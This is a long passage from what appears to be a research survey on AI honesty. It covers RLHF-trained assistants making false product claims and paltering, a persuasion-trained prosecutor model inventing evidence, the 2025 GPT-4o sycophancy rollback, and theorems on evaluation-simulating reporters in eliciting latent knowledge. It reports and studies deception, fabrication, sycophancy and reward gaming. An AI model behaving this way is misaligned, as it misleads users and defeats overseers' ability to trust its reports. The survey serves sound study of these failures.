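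*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a more natural version of the same situation, in which a seller's assistant can see a table of features for three products while the shopper sees only the prices. The paper's title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for truth. The models came from *RLHS*, an earlier study of hindsight feedback, and had been trained with RLHF for the shopper's immediate satisfaction. Liang and colleagues call such systems agents because of the outcomes they seem to prioritise, but this assistant only answered questions about products.

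In 1,200 shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues varied the product information given to the assistant. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the entry out. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases where the entry was left out and 11.8% of cases where the table showed the feature was absent. After RLHF, it did so in 84.5% and 67.9% of those cases. The share of cases in which it correctly reported that the feature was absent fell from 61.9% to 25.8%.

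It is natural to ask whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. Liang and colleagues estimated its belief in a statement from the probability it gave to the matching option in a multiple-choice question. They then calculated

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1-|r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between those probabilities and what the model claims. An honest speaker scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A speaker whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, while the beliefs themselves seem to have deteriorated much less than the reporting. This looks like a salesman's habit of answering "yes", which requires no tracking of the truth in order to invert it. It doesn't rule out deliberate deception in particular conversations, because a correlation over thousands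 of answers would not reveal it.

After RLHF, shoppers gave more than 80% of the replies the top satisfaction rating. But some replies led to worse purchases, especially those that used paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, an adviser who praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks is paltering. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of what shoppers bought. Paltering's effect nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, and it overtook unverified claims as the most damaging kind.

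The evidence for paltering and other rhetorical faults is weaker than the evidence for false product claims. Human raters hardly agreed about which replies contained such faults (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The increases were also much smaller in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where each of the four kinds of fault that Liang and colleagues measured rose by 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping task. False product claims are easier to check, since a second model only had to classify what the assistant had claimed and compare it with the table. They are the best evidence among these experiments for the missing case, in which the answerer has the correct information and the person it answers cannot see it.

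### Rewarding persuasion directly

RLHF rewards persuasion only by accident, but *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) made it the explicit reward. The model played the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to address a juror, played by another language model. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

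This system was closer to an agent than the reading or shopping models were. It was prompted to bring about a particular outcome, and it could adapt each message to the juror's last reply. It still acted only through text, and it was also instructed to be honest about what it presented.

A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tried to persuade a stubborn juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. It raised that estimate by 49 points before training and by 86, out of a possible 90, after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The types of misconduct that increased most were inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. In one trial the trained model cited "a public-house surveillance video". Fabrication also increased in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of the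 training.

Honest methods worked too. In 8,800 sampled trials, logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief, as were fabrication and distortion. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods. The juror also had little reason to do so, because it had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A real juror might have asked about the video. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people do, and the models they trained had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

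Wei and colleagues also asked how much of the fabrication was deception, where the model recognised that a claim was unsupported and made it anyway, and how much was hallucination, where it failed to recognise this. They collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, showed each one to the model with the case file, and asked whether the claim was true, either as a plain question or as a judge's interruption during the trial.

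Fabrications from late in training were more blatant, and any given version of the model recognised them more easily than those from earlier in training. But the model's ability to recognise fabrications declined as training went on, and it was worse in the middle of the trial than when the model was asked a plain question. Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination contributed, but they don't say how much each contributed overall. Even a correct answer of "false" doesn't prove deception, since a model may recognise a fabrication when asked about it without having represented it as one while writing.

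In one attempt to reduce the misconduct, training the model to detect its own fabrications made it almost perfect at detection but left its use of dishonest strategies nearly unchanged. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded during training. Some reasoning traces mentioned the prohibitions just before the model violated them. In these experiments, being able to detect false claims or being told which methods were forbidden had little influence on what the model wrote while the reward favored those claims and methods.

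Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each dishonest or coercive strategy that an auditing model found, and after 200 training steps the two main models used about 55% fewer of them. Persuasiveness improved by only about 27%, much less than without the penalty. The best compromise added a small set of clean demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, which cut dishonest and coercive strategies by 72% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger. Coercion fell more than distortion. The auditor could detect these strategies because it could compare every claim with a complete list of the evidence, which the reviewers of the footbridge reports don't have.

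### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experiments on small models don't show whether any of this happens in a commercial product. The best-documented case involves sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, all while only answering them in conversation. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

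The update combined several changes, including better use of stored memories about the user and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

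The tests before release resembled the approval column in the worked example. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to treating behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

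OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within days and published no measurements with it. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The case does show that a large laboratory can release a model that users rate highly and that the laboratory itself considers harmful a few days later.

### How sycophantic are current models, and why?

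Sycophancy persisted after that update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. On average, every model also agreed with users and flattered them, and newer models did so as much as older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini, reports a low average sycophancy score across 8,830 responses.

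Results like these depend heavily on the method. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of sycophancy changes substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. It also says that researchers usually rely on automated judges whose scores nobody has compared with human perceptions. In the Gemini audit, one automated judge scored both sycophancy and truthfulness in the same step, so the correlation between them may come partly from the judge. Users are also often right, and in those cases agreeing with them is the right response.

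Ignorance doesn't fully explain why models change their answers when users disagree. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested models on pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions. In one setup, the model gave one answer and a user replied with the other. In the second, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate. Models adopted the challenging answer more often when a user gave it in conversation than when they compared the two side by side. A casual remark with little or no argument also swayed them more than a formally worded critique.

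The newest evidence complicates the obvious explanation that approval training teaches models to agree with people. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias towards agreement in three large collections of human comparisons. They checked whether the preferred reply in each pair was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. It was more agreeable more often than less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a five-country collection designed to capture diverse values. In all three, the two replies most often tied.

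Average gaps this small could still matter, because selection compounds small differences and the gaps were uneven. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in the five-country collection, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Whether people reward flattery evidently depends heavily on who does the rating and under what instructions.

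Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other sources of pressure towards agreement. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy or social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement ended about 3 points higher than when the judge's instructions played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about 7 points without further training.

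*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation, that preference training causes sycophancy. It measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image. Across the nine pairings of model and benchmark, training on human or automated preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training.

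The largest later increase came from a different stage of training, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this further stage.

This is strong evidence that preference training is not the only or even the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about approval in general, because approval may also shape the fine-tuning data. OpenAI says its example answers for fine-tuning come from people or existing models. If an existing model has been through RLHF, its answers can pass on habits it learned there, and the people who choose the examples may also pick the ones they like. Yang and colleagues did not test for this. They found that in two of the three model families, the fine-tuning data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy about as strongly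 per example as the preference data did. There was also far more fine-tuning data.

Models can also win approval without sycophancy. A benchmark for agreement could miss the shopping assistant's false claims about a product, which need not echo the shopper's opinions, and the tangled programs, which involved no flattery. Some of the agreement also predates fine-tuning. Before training on any example answers, the three base models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers under pressure in 59% to 78% of cases. Fine-tuning reduced those rates.

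## Can a model trained only to predict human text deceive?

The base models that gave up correct answers when users objected had been trained only to predict text, without human ratings, so an explanation of their behavior has to start with that text. People write for a purpose, which is sometimes to mislead. If a prompt contains the first half of a liar's letter, an accurate prediction of the second half contains more lies.

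### Predicting a text without knowing its author

A predictor rarely has certain information about who wrote the text in front of it. Its best forecast is therefore an average over the possible authors, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_a P(a\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{text}\mid a,\text{prompt}).$$

Here $a$ is a possible author, and the last factor is the probability that this author would write the text. If a network's probabilities are accurate, they will match this sum even if the network doesn't compute it step by step.

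Suppose the footbridge drawings and the opening lines of a report fit an honest engineer with probability 70% and a seller hiding the weak joint with probability 30%. The honest engineer would disclose the fault 95% of the time and the seller 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The predictor then discloses it with probability

$$0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.10=0.695.$$

In the other 30.5% of its continuations, the predictor doesn't mention the joint. Its internal states still represent the fault in those cases, because predicting what the honest engineer would write requires that information. If the same drawings appear in what is clearly a sales brochure, with a 98% chance that a seller wrote it, the predictor discloses the fault in about 12% of continuations.

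Better prediction does not solve this problem, because as a predictor improves, it conceals the fault in brochures about as often as sellers do. The training penalty from the first section can be applied only to whether a brochure discloses the fault. A crude predictor that can't tell brochures from engineers' reports gives disclosure a probability of 69.5% and receives an average penalty of 1.09. If it recognises the brochure and lowers the probability to 12%, the penalty is 0.36. A predictor that behaved like a candid adviser and gave disclosure a probability of 99% would receive a penalty of 4.07, so training would make it less candid.

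Concealment can also persist through a conversation without any plan. After the predictor writes a page that omits the joint, that page becomes part of the prompt. Honest engineers rarely omit the fault, so the probability that the author is a seller rises from 30% to 89%. If the county engineer then asks about the joint directly, and each kind of author is as candid as before, the chance of disclosure is only 20%. The predictor generates each answer afresh from the text so far, even though the series of answers looks like a cover-up.

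### Mistakes that people repeat

People often write false things that they believe. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, explained what a mirror is. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

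With a standard question-answering prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers 20% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. In a family of similar open models, truthfulness fell from 44% in the smallest to 27% in the largest. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions behind the original questions more thoroughly. The 20% figure is not an estimate of GPT-3's accuracy in normal use, because just over half of the questions came from a set from which the researchers had removed any that GPT-3 consistently got right.

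The decline with size did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Even base models now seemed to improve with size, although they remained well below chat models of similar general ability. The paper attributes much of that gap to the further training that chat models receive. One possible reason base models improved is that better predictors are also better at recognising contexts in which people give correct answers. A base model predicts what the likely author would write, and someone answering a factual question may be well informed.

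Later scores on this benchmark call for some caution because the answer choices contain clues to which ones are true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, but it also contains such clues. In *Judging by the cover*, a September 2026 audit, a classifier that saw only surface features of the answers, such as length and hedging, picked the true one 68.9% of the time. A quarter of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the worst 314 of the 790 pairs brought the classifier close to chance and mostly preserved the ranking of real models, so comparisons between models are more reliable than their scores.

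### Whose lie is it?

Unlike someone who repeats a superstition, the seller of the footbridge knows that the brochure gives a false impression. When a base model writes the brochure, the seller does not exist, so it is less clear who is deceiving the buyer.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the model is playing a part. On their account, a base model has no beliefs or intentions of its own, so it cannot literally lie or be sincerely mistaken, but it can play a character who lies or is mistaken. They compare it to an improvising actor who has not settled on a single role. A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model playing the same part gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that also fits. The conversation narrows the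 set of possible characters in the same way, as when one omission made the seller much more likely.

To tell why a model gives a false answer, Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the answer to the same question many times. The answers will vary widely in meaning if the model is making things up, but will mostly agree if it is playing an honest character with wrong information. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup would keep naming France, the 2018 winners, as champions. A deceptive character may also give consistent answers to one listener, but its answers should change depending on what the listener knows.

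Their example is a base model prompted to overcharge for used cars. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model has to mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. An investigator could expose the dealer by playing both buyers. In the footbridge case, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of ten separate continuations of the brochure mentions the joint, but the county engineer would still have to work out which version to believe.

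The dealer example also shows that imitation can produce a more targeted lie than approval training without planning would. A model predicting what a dealer would say can use what a buyer has just revealed, because it has learned to predict human dealers, who do the same.

Shanahan and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the lie misleads the buyer whether or not anyone means it. They write that someone who has sent real money to a real bank account would take little comfort in learning that the system was only playing a role. They also limit their account to base models and acknowledge that the distinction between the model and its characters may begin to break down after further training.

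The role-play account still helps predict when the deception will stop, because a change of context should remove a character the model is playing but might not remove the system's own goal. Whether imitated deception counts as deception depends on the definition, but an overseer who approves the bridge has the same problem either way.

### How misleading are base models in conversation?

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the tuned versions that companies release as chatbots. In each conversation, one model knew a set of facts and spoke to a trusting listener played by another model. The speaker played a nutritionist, a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a charity worker asking for a donation, or a player bargaining over books, hats and balls. In the house task, for example,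 the seller knew that the house had a garage and a basement but was small, had no backyard and stood in a noisy area.

The researchers used five measures of deception, four of which came from earlier work. Their new one, belief misalignment, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $\phi$ lists the facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before the speaker's first statement and after its last, and $n$ is the number of statements. The double bars add up the errors across all the facts. The result is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth. This measure can detect deception by omission, which a count of false statements misses. In one conversation, a charity worker talked warmly about a planned kitchen and never admitted that the charity had not yet helped 100 children. An automated judge found no deceptive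 statements, but the donor came away believing that the charity had helped them. Of the five measures, belief misalignment agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the others.

Abdulhai and colleagues report only this measure for the comparison between base and tuned models. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more misleading conversations. None of the speakers in these results was instructed to deceive.

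| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Tuning lowered the score in five of the eight comparisons and raised it in both house viewings, sharply in the larger model. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but these scores don't show that. In most tasks, the base models misled listeners at least as much as the tuned models did, so approval training can't be the only source of misleading dialogue.

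These scores do not measure how often the models lied, and they may not show that the listener was worse off. In the house task, the original scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that did not change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs would score about 0.67. The larger base model's 0.20 would then mean it had informed the buyer fairly well. A base model can also confuse a listener by rambling, without concealing anything. The paper describes the tuned models' training as supervised fine-tuning in one place and as RLHF in another, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of approval.

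Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that sales pitches and exaggerated claims in the pre-training text may be one cause of the deception, but they did not test this by changing the text. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) comes closer to such a test, although its models had already been tuned to follow instructions. It mixed a small share of misaligned examples into the data for further supervised fine-tuning, which does not use ratings. With 2% of these examples, one model's deception rate on a benchmark rose from 18.9% to 22.8%, and with 20% it reached 26.3%. A second model's rate rose clearly only at about 30%, from 25.7% to 30.6%. General ability did not decline, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change. The experiment shows that a chatbot can pick up dishonesty by imitation, but not how much deception pre-training alone produces.

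### When the likeliest author is another AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as evidence about whatever process produced the text, which may be another AI system rather than a human. The paper gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been human grandmasters, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a computer. The better the document a user requests, the more likely the predictor is to attribute it to an AI.

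Suppose a predictor expects AI systems to have written one in 1,000 documents on some subject. One in ten of the AI documents reaches a certain standard, but only one in 100,000 of the human ones does. A prompt that implies this standard raises the probability of an AI author from 0.1% to about 91%. (These numbers are also invented.)

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for something that people are very unlikely to produce, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. The predictor might calculate that the most likely source of such a text is a deceptive AI that published a false solution to manipulate its readers. It would then write its best guess at that false solution. This could happen even if the predictor were not superintelligent and had never seen such an AI in its training text, as long as it gave some probability to such systems existing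 and could roughly predict what they would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a researcher who sincerely tries to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should therefore trust.

Hubinger and colleagues have only weak evidence that models can infer from a text that an AI wrote it. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended it with a note that "an AI writer" had written it. When they moved the question about authorship to the start, the model named someone called Sophia as the author. This suggests that the model had based its first answer on its own prose, but OpenAI had already tuned this version to follow instructions, which may have taught it to identify itself as an AI. The argument about manipulation also assumes that the system is a general predictor of the world, which Hubinger and colleagues treat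 as one hypothesis among several.

If Hubinger and colleagues are right, prediction is least safe when deceptive AIs are likely to exist, because the predictor may reproduce their work. Predicting the future is fairly safe when such AIs are unlikely to exist, but then there is also less danger to avoid. The researchers therefore recommend prompts that point towards human authors, preferably in situations without advanced AI.

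### What asking for an honest author can fix

The prompt affects which author the model predicts, so the county engineer could begin it with a sentence saying that an independent inspector with no stake in the sale wrote the report. If that raises the probability of an honest author from 70% to 99%, disclosure rises from 69.5% to 94% without any retraining.

However, asking for an honest author cannot raise disclosure above 95%, because even honest engineers sometimes leave the fault out. The limit is much lower when the fault is hard to find. If only one honest engineer in five would notice the weak joint, a perfect imitation of an honest engineer would disclose it at most 20% of the time, even if the predictor's internal states represented it every time.

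A seller might also write the statement about the inspector. Suppose 60% of deceptive sellers include such an assurance, but only 20% of honest engineers do. Adding it to the original prompt would then lower the probability of an honest author from 70% to 44%, and the probability of disclosure would fall to 47%. Hubinger and colleagues describe the general limitation that a user can condition a predictor on what someone could observe, such as a document that claims to be honest, but not directly on its author's honesty.

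In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 continued a paper titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" by writing that no single solution exists. When they added the name of a research organisation to the title, it wrote a report presented as a full solution. They point out that nobody can tell from this whether the report was the model's best attempt at a solution.

Experiments with honesty prompts have had mixed results. In *TruthfulQA*, a prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised GPT-3's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, while one that encouraged falsehood lowered it to 12.5%. But most of the gain came from answers that told the user little or nothing, such as "no comment", which Lin and colleagues counted as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

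In the dialogue study, the researchers also told speakers to be honest. Across the eight cases (two base models on four tasks), this lowered belief misalignment once, left it unchanged once and raised it six times, although some increases were tiny. Telling speakers to lie also had inconsistent effects, and the score fell in three of the eight cases. The base models may have been poor at following instructions because they had never been trained to do so. The tuned models could follow instructions, but in the house task the honesty prompt raised the scores of both tuned Llama models, from 0.49 to 0.65 in the smaller and from 0.68 to 0.75 in the larger.

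Developers can give a predictor stronger evidence of a document's source than a sentence in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues propose labelling the training text with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for a document from a reliable site. The model would then be less likely to confuse an inspection report with a brochure that imitates one. The labels would have to be accurate throughout training, because a predictor trained on false labels would learn to allow for them. Even an accurate label identifies only where a text appeared, and reliable sites also publish mistakes and occasionally lies. LawZero's Scientist AI instead relies on contextualisation, which rewrites the training text so that it reports each claim as something a source said.

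## Would correct feedback during training make the answers honest?

Approval training goes wrong when overseers reward mistakes, so developers might train only on questions whose answers they know for certain. For the footbridge system, these could be load calculations that reviewers can check and questions about old bridges whose joints have already cracked or held. Every reward would then go to a correct answer. But the county engineer wants to ask about a new joint, where nobody knows the answer yet, and the training data don't determine how the system will respond.

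### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planning program searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. The footage will look fine even if the actions swap the diamond for a convincing fake or feed the camera a false picture.

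To predict that footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a system's internal states represent about things its overseer cannot observe. Getting the system to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and only answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. It wouldn't have to explain how the tampering worked, because a plain "no" would be enough for people to reject the plan.

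People would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. Even if they label every case correctly, at least two very different reporters would fit the labels perfectly. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The other, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer. "Evaluation simulator" is a more general name, since the evaluator might be a program or a committee.

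The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters in a pair of worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond on the pedestal and one with it missing. The simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the translator answers "yes" only in the first.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the translator, because the predictor has already computed what is happening and translating its results may be the most natural way to answer. But they worry that training could produce the simulator instead, since the two reporters have exactly the same training loss. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator has an advantage because it can reproduce them.

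### Truthful answers and honest answers

In June 2026, researchers formalized this worry in two theorems. They used causal influence diagrams, in which some boxes stand for facts about the world, one for the system's answer and one for its reward. An arrow from one box to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and a table of probabilities specifies how. The answer's box has no fixed table, because training determines how the system answers.

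The researchers use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the system represents it. An answer is truthful if it matches the real world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model. In their example, a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. When the linesman makes a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. A second referee overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes, and this decision is also honest but not truthful.

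This definition covers only the system's best guess. A system that assigned a 51% probability to the footbridge being safe would be honest if it answered "yes", although the county engineer would want to know about the 49% chance that it was unsafe.

The researchers prove, for a broad class of simple settings, that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the system observes enough to settle the question and models the world well enough to use what it observes. This suggests an obvious way to train a system to be honest, which is to reward true answers. The method should work on questions that the evaluator can grade, but the theorems concern questions that the evaluator cannot grade.

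### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a software engineer labels 1,000 programs for training. Of these, 600 work and 400 have simple bugs, and she labels all of them correctly. The trained system then checks 1,000 new programs, including 100 with subtle bugs that she would miss. The system's internal states register these bugs. (The example comes from the researchers, but the numbers are invented.)

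| | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers that match her labels | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| New working programs passed | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| New simple bugs reported | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| New subtle bugs reported | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| New answers she would mark correct | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

If the engineer tested both systems on the new programs herself, she would wrongly choose the simulator, because she would think that the honest system had raised 100 false alarms and that the simulator had made no mistakes. The simulator reaches only the conclusions she would have reached anyway. It saves her time but can't catch anything she would miss, so it would be dangerous for her to treat its agreement as a second opinion.

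### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

Now suppose the training set also includes 50 programs with subtle bugs, and the engineer labels them "correct". The simulator matches all 1,050 labels, while the honest system matches only 1,000. According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A system is "robustly capable" if it gives the highest-scoring answers in every training situation. The theorem follows almost immediately from this definition, because the highest-scoring answers include the engineer's mistakes.

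A mistake by the evaluator is learnable if her most probable verdict, given the information available to the system, differs from the most probable truth. Random slips aren't learnable, because the correct answer is still the most likely to be rewarded. A consistent weakness is learnable only if it is strong enough. If she overlooks a recognisable kind of bug 40% of the time, reporting the bug still earns more reward on average, but at 60%, calling the code correct earns more.

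The theorem also assumes that the system makes a single decision, that the best answer depends on the circumstances, and that the answer cannot affect anything else that determines the reward. The evaluator therefore forms her verdict independently of the system's answer, and the system earns a reward if the two agree. This rules out persuasion, which played a large part in the experiments with RLHF, but wrong answers can still earn a reward without it.

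Hofstätter and colleagues came close to these conditions in an experiment with a judge that was reliably wrong about fruit, and their models learned to give false answers about fruit. But real systems rarely fit their training labels perfectly, and sometimes that makes them more accurate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong model avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes without ever seeing the right answers. Extra training on material related to the task, before it saw the weak labels, helped it answer more accurately.

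Harris and colleagues suggest that simplicity may explain this. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "report whether the code works" may be simpler than a rule that includes all the teacher's oversights. If so, a model should still learn mistakes that follow a simple pattern. They give sycophancy as an example, since agreeing with the user is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward. The mistakes a real system copies would then depend partly on how complicated those mistakes are. The theorem doesn't cover this because it considers only systems with perfect scores.

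### When every training label is correct

The second theorem covers the case developers would hope for, in which the evaluator's best guess is always correct during training. It assumes that the reward matches this guess, that the guess is wrong in at least one situation outside training, and that the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that do perfectly in training. Under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

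The proof compares two reward rules. One rewards the system for giving the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards it for agreeing with the evaluator. The best answers under the two rules differ only when the evaluator is wrong, which never happens in training. A system that always agrees with the evaluator therefore gets a perfect score in training, even if the developers meant to reward truth.

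The researchers apply their results to non-agentic systems too, including Scientist AI. The theorems are about "agents", but in the proofs an agent is just a rule for how to answer in each situation, so it need not plan or act. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Scientist AI's design only partly mitigates the ELK problem.

Developers can reduce the risk by making the training questions harder. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the vault while another watches. The person who tampers supplies the labels, so the labels are correct even when the tampering fools the observer. Similarly, a colleague could plant subtle bugs in programs and tell the developers where they are. A system that imitated the original engineer would lose points.

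The system would not lose points if it imitated a more careful person. The colleague might exploit one of a hundred known weaknesses, while the engineer thinks to check only three. A system that worked out what someone would conclude after checking all hundred would still get a perfect score. It would be wrong only about faults that no human could recognise, such as an attack that relies on unknown physics in the computer's transistors. The theorem would still apply, but if 95 of the 100 subtle bugs in the table were of kinds that people know about, the number of wrong answers would fall from 100 to 5.

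The theorem does not apply at all where the evaluator is never wrong, which is nearly true of automatic checks on mathematical proofs.

### How much does "may" prove?

The second theorem gives no probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. The researchers call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The proof shows that an evaluation simulator gets a perfect score, and the conclusion that training may produce one then follows directly from assuming indifference. The same argument would show that training on short programs may produce a system that is honest only about short programs. Perfect scores are compatible with countless strange rules, most of which nobody expects a network to learn.

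The researchers also claim more in their summary than they prove. They say there that no training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system. But a method can use only such feedback and still favour one kind of system, because of the network's architecture or the algorithm that adjusts its weights. The proof covers only indifferent methods, so it would not apply to this one. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a system trained on error-free answers will choose between truth and simulation for inscrutable reasons, or "just flip a coin". Real training is unlikely to favour both equally, so it matters which one it favours.

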